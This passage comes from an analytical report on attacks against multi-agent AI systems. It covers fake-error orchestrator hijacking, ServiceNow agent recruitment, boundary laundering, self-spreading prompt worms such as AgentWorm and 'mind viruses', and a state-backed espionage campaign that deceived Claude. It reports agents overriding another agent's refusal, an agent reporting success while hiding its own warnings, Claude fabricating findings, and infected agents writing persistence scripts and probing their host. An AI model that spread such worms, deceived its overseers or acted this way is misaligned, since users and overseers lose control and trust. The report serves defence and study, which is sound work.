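A typical team in the experiments had an orchestrator, an agent that opened files, one that browsed the web, one that wrote code and one that ran it. The orchestrator gives an agent a task, reads its report and chooses the next step. The report may contain data, such as the text of a document, and metadata, such as a notice that the document would not open. The orchestrator needs the metadata to plan, for example to send the browsing agent to a new address when a page has moved. But data and metadata both reach the orchestrator as text, so an attacker can write data that looks like metadata.

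Suppose a user asks what is in an email attachment. The file contains the attacker's program and a fake error message claiming that access is denied and that the only way to read the file is to run it as a program. The file agent reports what it found, and the orchestrator treats the error as an obstacle and asks the code-running agent to run the file. The program then opens a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the user's computer.

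Each agent has done more or less its normal job. The request looks more trustworthy at each step because the orchestrator gets it from its own file agent, and the code-running agent gets it from the orchestrator. In the web version, a page first leads the team to download a file, and opening that file starts the chain of requests.

Triedman and colleagues distinguish this attack from indirect prompt injection because it targets the team's plan instead of a single agent. Under the definition used in this report, it also counts as indirect prompt injection.

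### Success rates in three frameworks

The researchers attacked three open-source frameworks for building agent teams, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with near-default settings. They tried three ways of running an AutoGen team. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a written record of progress, Selector has an orchestrator without that record, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. The table shows how often the web attack succeeded in 60 runs for each combination of team and model. The last two columns give the success rates for older prompt injections and for users' open requests to run malicious code.

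| Team | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average | Older injections | Open request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% | – | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% | 0% | 50% |

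The averages here are calculated from the paper's results for each model. The paper's own averages are lower, at 45 to 64 per cent. Its AutoGen averages for web pages match its model-by-model results for local files, and its averages for local files match the results for web pages, so two columns were probably swapped. By either set of averages, the attack worked about half the time or more.

Round-Robin has no orchestrator to mislead, but the attack worked at least as well on it as on the other AutoGen teams. Its agents can see part of each other's work, which seems to be enough for the false error to spread.

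Against AutoGen, a single page containing both the false error and the program succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time. A page that showed the attack text only as a picture succeeded 27 to 36 per cent of the time, so a filter that reads only text would have missed a working attack. The agents also occasionally acted on the transcript of a video in which the attack was read aloud.

The researchers also tried to steal a user's personal details on Crew AI. With GPT-4o in every role, the theft succeeded 27 per cent of the time from a web page, compared with 62 per cent for the reverse shell. It took more steps than the reverse shell, and teams with the stronger model as orchestrator generally completed it more often.

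All of this took place in a laboratory, where the researchers altered the code-running agent to stop and leave a marker instead of running the malicious program. The models were already ageing when the paper appeared in March 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's products. The mechanism depends less on the model, because any useful orchestrator has to respond to errors.

### When one agent refuses and the team goes ahead

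Teams using GPT-4o refused 72 per cent of open requests to run malicious code and never ran the code. Teams using the same model ran it in 58 to 90 per cent of the web attacks. Triedman and colleagues conclude that a team can do something its members would refuse to do, and their logs contain several examples.

In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file agent then wrote one itself, with a comment warning against executing it, and the code-running agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning them. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code.

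A refusal affects only the agent that makes it, unless the others learn the reason. An orchestrator can treat "I won't do this because it is dangerous" as one more failed attempt, and its job is to find another way when an attempt fails. In another AutoGen run, the team finished describing a harmless file, then explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

These logs show that a team can override a refusal, but the paper gives no count of how often this happened. The success rates also don't isolate the effect of having a team, because the open request and the false error differed in wording and the researchers did not give the same false error to a single agent with all the tools. A single agent might have fallen for it just as often, as Cline's agent worked alone and fell for a similar story about a broken tool.

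### Requests from a fellow agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting a model to install malware. In direct injection, the command was in the prompt. In poisoned retrieval, it was hidden in a document that the agent looked up to answer an ordinary question. In the third test, one agent looked up the document and passed the command to another agent, which had access to the command line.

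The paper's results changed a great deal between versions. The figures here come from the current version, with the earlier ones included for comparison.

| Route | Vulnerable models, current version (18 tested) | Vulnerable models, earlier version (17 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 94.4% | 41.2% |
| Poisoned retrieval | 83.3% | 52.9% |
| Request from another agent | 100% | 82.4% |

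These figures are shares of vulnerable models, not attack success rates. In the current version, a model counts as vulnerable if any of six malicious prompts worked on it at least once, so a model compromised by only one prompt counts the same as one compromised by all six.

The earlier figures suggested that models were most likely to follow malicious instructions from other agents, then those in documents, then those from users. The current figures hardly support that ranking. Direct injection now works on more models than poisoned retrieval does, and on only one fewer of the 18 than requests from another agent. The gap between requests from another agent and the other two routes is somewhat larger for single prompts. The most successful prompt overall worked on every model when it came from another agent, and its combined rate of 85.2 per cent implies an average of about 78 per cent for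 the other two routes.

Trust between agents may not explain all of that gap. In the earlier version, the researchers asked the agent in the direct test to judge whether the text was malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. The agent in the third test was told only to work "efficiently and securely". A model is more likely to notice malicious text when it has just been asked to check for it.

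Lupinacci and colleagues also tested three models with more limited tools. They replaced the command line with a tool meant only to check whether another computer responds. An agent working alone could still be tricked into passing an extra command through that tool. When a second agent had the tool, the attack failed because that agent took only the computer's address from the message and dropped the rest. But when the researchers gave the second agent a file-search tool with a built-in option for running commands, all three models carried out the attack.

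### ServiceNow's helpful colleagues

Many companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets and internal requests. Its Now Assist platform supplies AI agents for this work, and an agent that cannot finish a task alone can look for another to help. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, found that a support ticket could exploit this feature. AppOmni published the finding in November 2025.

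In Costello's demonstration, the attacker was an employee who could create tickets but not read other people's. The employee created a ticket with instructions in its description to copy a confidential ticket into the employee's own, and to find another agent if necessary. An administrator later asked an agent to categorise the employee's ticket. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, so the system brought in a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied the confidential text into the employee's ticket, where the employee could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to send data out by email and to give an attacker's account administrator rights.

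TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes this as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones, which is true of their tools but not of their access rights. By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who started the task, so both agents were acting as the administrator. The ticket's author was the one with few rights, which makes this another case of a confused deputy.

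Three default settings made the recruitment possible. The available language models supported the search for other agents, agents published to the same channel joined the same team automatically, and each was visible to the others. A company could change the team and visibility settings and require a person to approve each use of a tool that edits records or sends email. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow confirmed to him that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation.

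The settings allowed the instruction to reach a more powerful agent, but the attack also depended on the first agent treating a stranger's ticket as an order. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout and did not stop it. Putting the agents in separate teams would limit the damage, but an agent could still follow instructions planted in a ticket. AppOmni gives no success rate and names no victims. On 19 November, AppOmni (2025) announced a product to monitor ServiceNow's agents, so it had a commercial interest in the finding.

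### Whether extra agents weaken or strengthen a system

Adding agents can make an attack easier or harder, depending on how they are connected. Suppose each of three agents falls for a trick one time in ten, independently of the others. The attack succeeds about 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³) if it needs to fool only one of them, but 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1³) if it has to fool all three. Real agents are not independent, especially when they run on the same model. Later agents may also be judging a request that now seems to come from another agent on the team.

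None of the studies here makes the most direct comparison, which would test the same model with the same tools and attacks, first alone and then as part of a team. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had released code or other materials. Most of the evidence in those 22 came from single agents rather than complex teams.

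Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. Attacks through tool results, such as a poisoned document, succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for attacks through messages between agents and 28 per cent for attacks on the orchestrator's coordination. They then added a separate agent that monitored the team's messages for unexpected recipients or departures from the normal order of work. This reduced the success rate to 4.5 per cent for attacks on the orchestrator, but only to 38 per cent for attacks through tool results.

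The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated from 2024, and each figure is the highest result among three models. The set of attack texts was fixed, so an attacker who knew about the watcher might do better.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run with newer models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the orchestrator and the agents under it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The user first asked for a harmless rule in the system's memory file, then for a change that would let it skip permission checks on system folders. Each time, the orchestrator had one agent write the text and another verify it. The second agent confirmed the wording and position but never considered what the new rule would allow. In the last session, the user asked to see a protected password file. The orchestrator had both agents assess the request before acting, and it did not read the file.

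It was a single run, and the dangerous requests came from the user instead of a planted document. But the two agents stayed the same throughout, while the question the orchestrator asked them changed. In another case from the study, the agent that had given risky advice received permission to change files. The agent that had given safer advice could only describe the configuration, so its advice was of little use because it couldn't stop the other agent.

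*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, an October 2026 study, reports limited and mixed evidence. In a group chat experiment, attackers mostly failed to extract a secret, and when one agent did reveal it, the other two did not repeat it. In a team with a coordinating agent, one prompt failed in all five trials when sent once but succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times. Five trials are too few to give a reliable rate.

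A team of agents can be vulnerable even when each agent is well protected. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* using CaMeL, a design that splits an agent between two models. One model sees only the user's request and writes a fixed plan as a short program. The other reads outside text but cannot use tools. A malicious web page can therefore change the data the plan handles, but it can't add a step to the plan.

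The researchers built a team of three such agents, running on GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants from a database. They had hidden an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans, but the orchestrator's request to the messaging agent included the summary, which contained the hidden instruction. The messaging agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so its planning model read the instruction and added the extra email.

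Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and argue that it is a general problem. A system has control-flow integrity if only the user's request and other trusted information determine which actions its plan can include. They show that a hierarchy of two or more agents lacks this property whenever some tool returns untrusted text, even if each agent has the property on its own. The proof assumes fairly flexible agents. For example, it assumes that for any given tool, some user request will make an agent call it and return the result. The proof shows that an attack path exists, but it doesn't show that attackers will often succeed.

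On a benchmark of agent teams, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without the CaMeL defence and 0.2 per cent of the time with it in each agent. The rate fell to zero when the agents also passed outside text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model could not read. This made the teams somewhat worse at completing their tasks, though the effect was small with the strongest models.

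## Messages that copy themselves from agent to agent

In the attacks on agent teams, the attacker's text only had to reach an agent with the right tool. Some attack texts also contain an instruction to pass them on. If the agents that read such a text obey, the attack can keep spreading after the attacker stops sending messages. Researchers call this a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. The worms described here spread by misleading language models, whereas the one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) uses a language model to break into machines.

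### Morris II

The best-known early example, Morris II, is named after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested it with Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). Morris II targeted email assistants that keep incoming mail in a searchable store, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. A malicious email contained a prompt that led the model to repeat the prompt in whatever it wrote. When an assistant retrieved that email while drafting a reply, it copied the prompt into the reply, which the recipient's assistant then stored.

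A later demonstration, AgentHopper, spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain*, worms went through more stages than any other category of attack, and two of the three worms reached five stages. Three is a small sample, and a worm has to spread by definition, which adds a stage that other attacks can skip.

Morris II stopped spreading once an assistant no longer retrieved the email. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness and add that Morris II was tested on simplified email assistants. This group, which did not write the survey of agent security, built a worm for an agent that people use.

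### How AgentWorm takes over an OpenClaw agent

The target was OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. It runs continuously, can browse the web and connects to more than 50 messaging services, so it often shares a channel with strangers and their agents. The project's own data showed over 40,000 active copies in April 2026.

Text files in the agent's folder control how it behaves. SOUL.md describes its personality and values, and AGENTS.md contains its working rules, including what to do when a session starts. OpenClaw loads both into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session, without checking who last changed them. The agent can edit these files, and by default its edits don't need anyone's approval.

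AgentWorm works in three phases. In the persistence phase, an infected agent suggests additions to another agent's AGENTS.md and presents them as normal set-up. If the other agent agrees, it adds steps to its start-up routine and a rule to share those steps whenever it replies in a group.

The execution phase begins with the next session, when OpenClaw loads the altered file and the agent carries out the new steps as though its owner had written them. The researchers tried three payloads: collecting information about the computer, wasting its processing power, and fetching further instructions from the attacker's website. The third payload, like ZombieAgent's planted memory, lets the attacker change the instructions later without infecting the agent again.

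The message spreads because of the rule about groups. In one trace, an infected agent welcomed a newcomer called Bob and proposed the additions. Bob made the additions and ran the payload. When another newcomer, Carol, said hello, Bob welcomed her with the same proposal, less than two minutes after receiving it.

An infected agent can spread the text by sharing a link to a web page that contains it, recommending a skill that adds it during installation, or putting it directly in a message. The web page and the skill give every victim an identical copy. In a direct message, each agent's model has to write the text out again and may introduce errors.

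### Results from 2,250 trials

The researchers tested every combination of three routes, three payloads and five models, with 50 trials of each. An infected agent had up to three attempts per trial and up to eight turns of conversation per attempt. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the instructions, ran the payload after a restart and passed the text on. By this measure, 63 per cent of trials succeeded.

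| Model | Saved the instructions | Ran the payload | Passed the text on | All three | All three, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |

Some agents passed the text on without running its payload. Kimi agents often saved the instructions but refused to execute suspicious commands at the next start. They passed the text on in 55 per cent of trials but completed all three phases in only 40 per cent, so they spread the worm this way in about 15 per cent. An owner who looks only for harmful commands would not notice that such an agent was infected.

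The average success rate on the first attempt was about 46 per cent. Repeating the request raised the rate by 8 points for GLM-5 and by 24 for DeepSeek.

The figures suggest that success depends partly on what the payload does, although the researchers conclude that it does not. Information-gathering payloads succeeded in 69 per cent of trials and remote-control payloads in 57 per cent, with 750 trials of each. The gap was wider for direct messages on GLM-5, at 62 per cent compared with 16 per cent, so some models' responses evidently do depend on what they are asked to install.

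In all 90 further trials, the worm's text was still in AGENTS.md after the infected agent had restarted five times. In another 90 trials, the worm could spread through a chain of up to five agents. It travelled an average of 4.8 hops when spread by skill, 4.1 by web page and 3.0 by direct message. Direct messages weakened as agents reworded them, for example when an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague. These follow-up tests appear to have used MiniMax, the study's default model and the easiest to infect, so chains of other models would probably be shorter.

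### Malicious skills

Skills were the most effective route, with a success rate of 82 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for direct messages and 51 per cent for web pages. Even against GLM-5, which resisted the other two routes fairly well, skills succeeded 90 per cent of the time. Only Kimi had a much lower rate, at 53 per cent.

OpenClaw users get skills from ClawHub, a marketplace where anyone can publish. ClawHub scans packages for malware automatically but doesn't require human review. An installed skill has all the agent's privileges. The agent should trust the skill's set-up instructions only moderately, but they can tell it to edit AGENTS.md, which contains the rules it trusts most. A malware scanner may miss the attack because the harmful part can be a paragraph of ordinary English.

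The 82 per cent figure may not account for the chance that an agent or its owner would refuse to install the malicious skill. Zhang and colleagues list pre-installed skill packages among the parts of the experiment that they scripted, so the skill may already have been in place.

Dash and colleagues also tested the worm on Hermes, the other agent in their memory study. Hermes checks each new skill against more than 65 rules. It blocked the original payloads every time, but all three reworded versions passed without a warning. The worm succeeded in 57 per cent of 60 trials, compared with 91 per cent for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Part of the difference comes from the way Hermes loads skills. It reads only a short description at the start of a session and opens the full text when a conversation calls for it, so some infected agents never reached the payload.

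The researchers did not test the web route on Hermes, because Hermes blocks private network addresses and their test page had one. A real attacker would use a public address, which that rule would not block.

### A model of an outbreak

Zhang and colleagues used an epidemiological model to estimate how AgentWorm would spread among 40,000 agents. In the model, each infected agent contacts *k* others per cycle and infects each of them with a probability equal to the attack success rate (ASR). At the start, when very few other agents are infected, one agent causes *k* × ASR new infections per cycle. With *k* set at 5 and MiniMax's success rate of 84 per cent, that is 5 × 0.84 = 4.2.

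Owners also clean a share γ of the infected agents in each cycle, and cleaned agents can be reinfected. To compare spread with cleanup, the researchers convert both to continuous rates. Without cleanup, one infected agent becomes 1 + *k*·ASR infected agents in a cycle, which corresponds to a growth rate of βc = ln(1 + *k*·ASR). Cleanup leaves a share 1 − γ of the infections, which corresponds to a removal rate of γc = −ln(1 − γ).

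As the worm spreads, more of an infected agent's contacts already have it, so each infected agent infects others at a lower rate, βc(1 − *I*), where *I* is the infected share. The outbreak levels off when this rate equals γc, which happens at an infected share of 1 − γc/βc.

Kimi had the lowest attack success rate, 40 per cent, so *k*·ASR is 2 and βc is ln 3, or about 1.099. If owners clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, γc is about 0.051 and the infected share is 1 − 0.051/1.099, or about 95 per cent. The outbreak ends only if γc exceeds βc, which means γ > *k*·ASR/(1 + *k*·ASR). For Kimi, owners would have to clean more than two thirds of infected agents every cycle.

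| Success rate | New infections per agent in the first cycle | Infected share if owners clean 5% per cycle | Infected share if they clean 50% | Cleaning needed to end the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Kimi) | 2.0 | 95% | 37% | over 67% |
| 63% (average) | 3.15 | 96% | 51% | over 76% |
| 84% (MiniMax) | 4.2 | 97% | 58% | over 81% |

The researchers conclude that cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak, but they tested only rates of 5 and 50 per cent. In their model, faster cleaning would prevent one. Whether anyone could clean that fast depends on the length of a cycle, which they don't give in minutes or days. Removing two thirds of infections every ten minutes would need automation, but removing that share every month might not.

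The 95 per cent figure depends much more on the assumptions than on the 2,250 trials. With five contacts and 5 per cent cleaning, a worm that succeeded one time in ten would still infect 87 per cent of agents. The number of contacts matters a great deal, and the researchers call five a conservative number but did not measure it. An agent that talks only to its owner has no contacts. When they tried one contact (*k* = 1) with the average success rate, cleaning half the infections per cycle was enough to end the outbreak.

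The model also assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. If agents instead belonged to closed groups of six, each would still have the model's five contacts, but a worm that started in one group could infect only six agents. Real networks lie between these extremes, since some agents belong to several groups and others to none.

The formula can understate the worm's spread because it counts only infections in which the payload runs, and agents that don't run it can still spread the worm. If Kimi's rate for passing the text on replaced its overall rate, *k*·ASR would rise from 2 to 2.75. The model could also overstate the spread because a cleaned agent in it is as easy to infect as before, whereas an owner who has just removed a worm might well change the settings that let it in.

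The success rates come from a laboratory test in which all the agents ran on one computer and a relay program stood in for the messaging services. The agents had no other conversations to distract them, and no person was there to ask why one agent wanted to change another's rules. Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to be slower and to succeed less often at each hop. They estimate in one place that MiniMax agents would approach saturation after five cycles, and in another after seven or eight. If infections start with one agent and grow by a factor of 5.2 per cycle, there are only about 3,800 after five cycles, so the longer estimate fits their model better.

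### What stopped AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues tested defences on every model except Nemotron. They first tested written rules like those OpenClaw users recommend to each other, adding them to the agent's instruction files.

| Rules added | Web page | Skill | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution about outside content and actions | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
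| The same, plus treating outside content as data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| The same, plus refusing requests to change configuration files | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

Only the strictest rules made a large difference. The rise from 65 to 75 per cent for skills is probably due to chance, because each route was tried only 20 times with each set of rules, so the difference is two trials. When the strictest rules failed, the agent had usually read the rule and the worm's instructions in the same file, given them equal weight and followed the worm's instructions because they were more specific.

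OpenClaw's built-in controls work outside the model, and one of them limits the commands an agent may run. With this control on, no payload ran, but 75 per cent of agents still saved the worm's text and 70 per cent still passed it on, because OpenClaw edits files and sends messages through separate tools, which the control does not limit.

Sandboxing stopped the worm in every trial. It confines the agent's tools to an isolated container, and OpenClaw discards any changes to AGENTS.md when the session ends. Even if the model follows the worm's instructions, it can't alter the real file. The agent presumably can't keep useful changes to its rules either, and the study did not measure how much less useful a sandboxed agent would be.

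Hardly anyone seems to use this protection. The researchers searched GitHub for public OpenClaw configuration files and found 82 they could read. None had sandboxing on, and three restricted which commands the agent could run. Fifty-one required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't stop a message in a channel the agent has already joined. People who publish their configuration may be less careful than others, so some of the 40,000 copies may have sandboxing on.

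Inconvenience explains some of this. One user reported losing 20 to 30 minutes a day to approval requests and went back to an older version. Another found that choosing "Always Allow" for a harmless command also gave the agent permission to use the whole command line.

### A worm that crosses between frameworks

AgentWorm had to be adapted before it could infect Hermes. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), a preprint from May, reports a worm that moved between different kinds of agent without being adapted. Zha and Wang tested three open-source frameworks, which they call A, B and C because the developers were still working on fixes.

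The worm uses the heartbeat, a scheduled check in which an agent reads a file of pending tasks and decides whether to act. An attacker posts a message in a shared channel, and an agent saves part of it to the task file. At the next heartbeat, the agent reads the file and posts the text in the channel, where other agents pick it up. After the first message, the worm spreads without human action. Its speed depends on the time between heartbeats, so agents that check every few minutes could spread it quickly.

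Zha and Wang also addressed the rewording that shortened AgentWorm's chains of direct messages. One model proposed attack texts, another summarised and paraphrased them as an agent would, and a third judged whether the essential instructions had survived. Texts chosen this way withstood rewording better than ordinary ones, though the preprint gives no figures.

Zha and Wang's worm completed a three-hop chain within each framework and another across frameworks, but they report most results as ticks in a table rather than as figures. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied 100 per cent of the time, in trials whose number they don't state. Their paper shows that such a worm can cross between frameworks, but AgentWorm is the better guide to how often an infection succeeds.

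One of their tests casts some doubt on the perfect score for sandboxing. When they stopped agents on Framework A from writing files, the worm could no longer persist but could still spread. With AgentWorm, sandboxing stopped both. The most likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues tested spreading in a fresh conversation, after the sandbox had discarded the altered file, so an agent that repeated the message in the conversation where it arrived would not have counted as spreading it. A sandbox can clear the infection from each agent while a fast-moving message still circulates among agents that are active at the same time.

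Zha and Wang propose a defence called RTW-A, based on the observation that a persistent worm needs three events to happen in order: an agent writes an outsider's text to a file, the system later loads that file into the context window, and the agent then takes a high-risk action. Each event is normal in itself, so ordinary permissions don't prevent the sequence.

RTW-A breaks the sequence at several points, all of them outside the model:

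- The program that runs the agent labels any file containing untrusted text, and won't load it while the agent is able to take high-risk actions.
- No agent can change the core configuration files while it is running.
- Long-term memory accepts only entries in a fixed format, which has no room for general instructions.
- After the agent has read anything from outside, high-risk actions are off limits or need approval.

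Zha and Wang prove that a worm cannot complete the sequence under these rules. The proof assumes that the program detects every relevant file read and every high-risk action, and that its labels are always right. It also assumes that the program blocks forbidden actions outright, although the rules let a person approve them, and that person can approve one by mistake.

Strict enforcement could severely limit what an agent can do. Sending messages to other agents counts as a high-risk action, and an agent in a group chat constantly reads outside text, so it would need approval for nearly every message it sent to another agent. The preprint reports that RTW-A blocked every attack on Framework A without disrupting normal work, but it gives no figures for legitimate actions blocked or for delay.

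### "Mind viruses" and a one-paragraph warning

Both of these worms look like technical set-up or routine work. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents could also persuade each other to adopt an idea. Their August preprint, *Mind Viruses*, comes from researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on.

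In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers planted an idea in one agent's instructions and allowed that agent only to message the others. After 30 turns, they used a language model to check the other agents' memory files, counting an agent as infected only if its file clearly promoted the idea. A call for AI systems to dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread more widely.

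Some infected Gemini agents abandoned their coding work and wrote scripts to keep the message in place. In one of 20 trials, an agent even probed the settings of the cloud machine it ran on. The idea spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent and had to rely on it to tell the rest.

A second experiment was closer to AgentWorm. Pairs of agents talked for ten turns each, then lost everything except their files. Each infected agent then met a new partner. The researchers had another model rewrite the attack texts over many generations, keeping those that spread best. Some texts carried an idea, and others an action, such as saving a cryptocurrency advertisement, deleting files or running an unknown installation script.

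The ideas tended to change as they spread. One text about AI rights turned into a general pledge for agents to take each other seriously, and it spread just as well after losing its original point. An attacker who wants a particular result has to prevent this drift, and the most stable texts did so by including an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word.

The infection rate depended heavily on which file an agent saved the text in. Agents that saved it in SOUL.md, which loads automatically, infected their next partner 55 per cent of the time. Those that saved it elsewhere did so 17 per cent of the time, mostly because they never brought it up. If an infected agent succeeds with probability *p*, it needs more than 1/*p* contacts for the worm to grow. At 55 per cent, that is about two contacts. This is the condition *k* × ASR > 1 from the AgentWorm model, derived here from a separate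 experiment.

Sonnet 4.6 refused and warned its partner, even when the researchers planted the text in its own SOUL.md. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, so a capable model isn't necessarily safe, as Gray Swan's contest also found.

Adding one paragraph to SOUL.md stopped all four action texts from spreading. The paragraph warned that some agents carry ideas that spread themselves, and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of such an idea. Some of the warned agents persuaded their infected partners to delete the text. The researchers then tried more than 150 texts over 15 generations to get past the warning on Haiku 4.5. No text spread beyond one hop, and the most successful one made that hop about 5 per cent of the time.

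Written rules did far worse against AgentWorm, where 37 per cent of attacks succeeded even under the strictest rules. The wording may explain part of this. The rules forbade changes to configuration files but did not mention messages that ask for copies of themselves, the one feature that a worm of this type needs and cannot easily replace. The two studies also had only one model in common, DeepSeek, and AgentWorm's agents could try three times. A skill that quietly edits AGENTS.md might not look like a request to pass something on. Nobody has yet tested the one-paragraph warning against AgentWorm, though the experiment would be useful and inexpensive.

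Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the present risk as real but limited. A harmful mind virus is hard to create and often fails on other models, and a simple warning can stop it. Attackers also often don't need one. Someone who takes over one coding agent usually controls the whole machine already, and someone who wants to reach every agent on a public site can simply post there many times. The researchers expect mind viruses to become more useful to attackers if companies connect many specialised agents, so that the one with valuable permissions is several hops from the outside. A large outbreak would also be hard to end, because any agent left infected could reinfect the others.

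### The search for worms in the wild

None of these studies reports a worm that spread from agent to agent among real users. Zha and Wang's worm and AgentWorm both stayed on the researchers' own systems. The best evidence from outside those systems comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who searched a collection of posts made up to 18 March 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

After removing a large spam campaign, the researchers searched the remaining posts, about 700,000, for wording such as requests to repost something or to change SOUL.md. They used a language model to check the 35,000 matches and found about 2,000 apparent attempts to start something like a mind virus, from about 400 accounts. They then traced each attempt through later posts with the same links or wording.

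Attempts were common, but the researchers found no clear success. One post asked agents to write in a particular forum, save the request in their memory and add it to everything they posted. Seven accounts that posted in sync produced most of the traffic, and a few other agents joined in. When the seven stopped, nearly all the others did too, which suggests that the request never spread beyond the agents that first read it.

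"Crustafarianism", a mock religion for agents, spread somewhat better. Its posts included an installation command that overwrote an agent's SOUL.md and memory with the religion's own text, much as a malicious skill could. Activity continued for a while after the main account slowed down. But other agents made fewer than ten posts containing the command, and people had also been sharing the religion's website, so some agents may have joined because their owners told them to.

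The researchers also built a private copy of Moltbook and tried to spread their own texts on it. Their usual methods failed because unrelated posts diluted the attack and agents trusted posts less than direct messages. They had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash only after adding an installation script that replaced SOUL.md, so they no longer had to persuade the agent to save the text.

The search would have missed a worm that avoided obvious phrases. It covered one public website during the site's first months, so it could not have found a worm in a company's private channels, where agents are more likely to trust each other and have more valuable permissions.

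## When the agent carries out the attack

Text worms spread by getting one agent after another to follow a stranger's instructions. In the cases below, agents broke into other people's computers, or tried to, and made many of the decisions themselves. Someone may have deceived the agent about what it was doing or directed it to attack, or the agent may have decided on its own to attack as a way of finishing another task. Only the cases involving deception are cognitive exploits.

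### Espionage presented as a security test

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

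Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators lied to it. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and said Claude was helping with defensive testing. The lie was plausible because companies hire outsiders to attack their networks, and the same commands can be a crime or a routine service depending on whether the network's owner has agreed.

The operators' software also split each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the sub-agents did not see the wider operation, so they lacked facts that might have shown them the cover story was false.

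Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but does not explain how it measured this. Human operators kept control of the main decisions. They chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

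Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do, so it was well placed to describe that part of the operation, but outsiders can check very little of its account. The company names no victims, does not explain why it attributes the operation to China, and publishes no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. It also does not reproduce the prompts, so nobody else can judge how convincing the cover story was. At least one of Claude's tasks, sorting stolen data by intelligence value, fits that story badly because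 a company testing its own defences would rarely need it. Anthropic, which sells AI, also uses the case to argue that defenders should adopt it.

If Anthropic's account is right, the group carried out a cognitive exploit against Claude by deceiving it. The deceiver was Claude's own user, so this was also a jailbreak. The organisations that were harmed had no part in the conversation. Claude was not a confused deputy in the usual sense, because it had no legitimate access to their systems. It got in through conventional software flaws and stolen credentials, so only the attack on Claude was cognitive.

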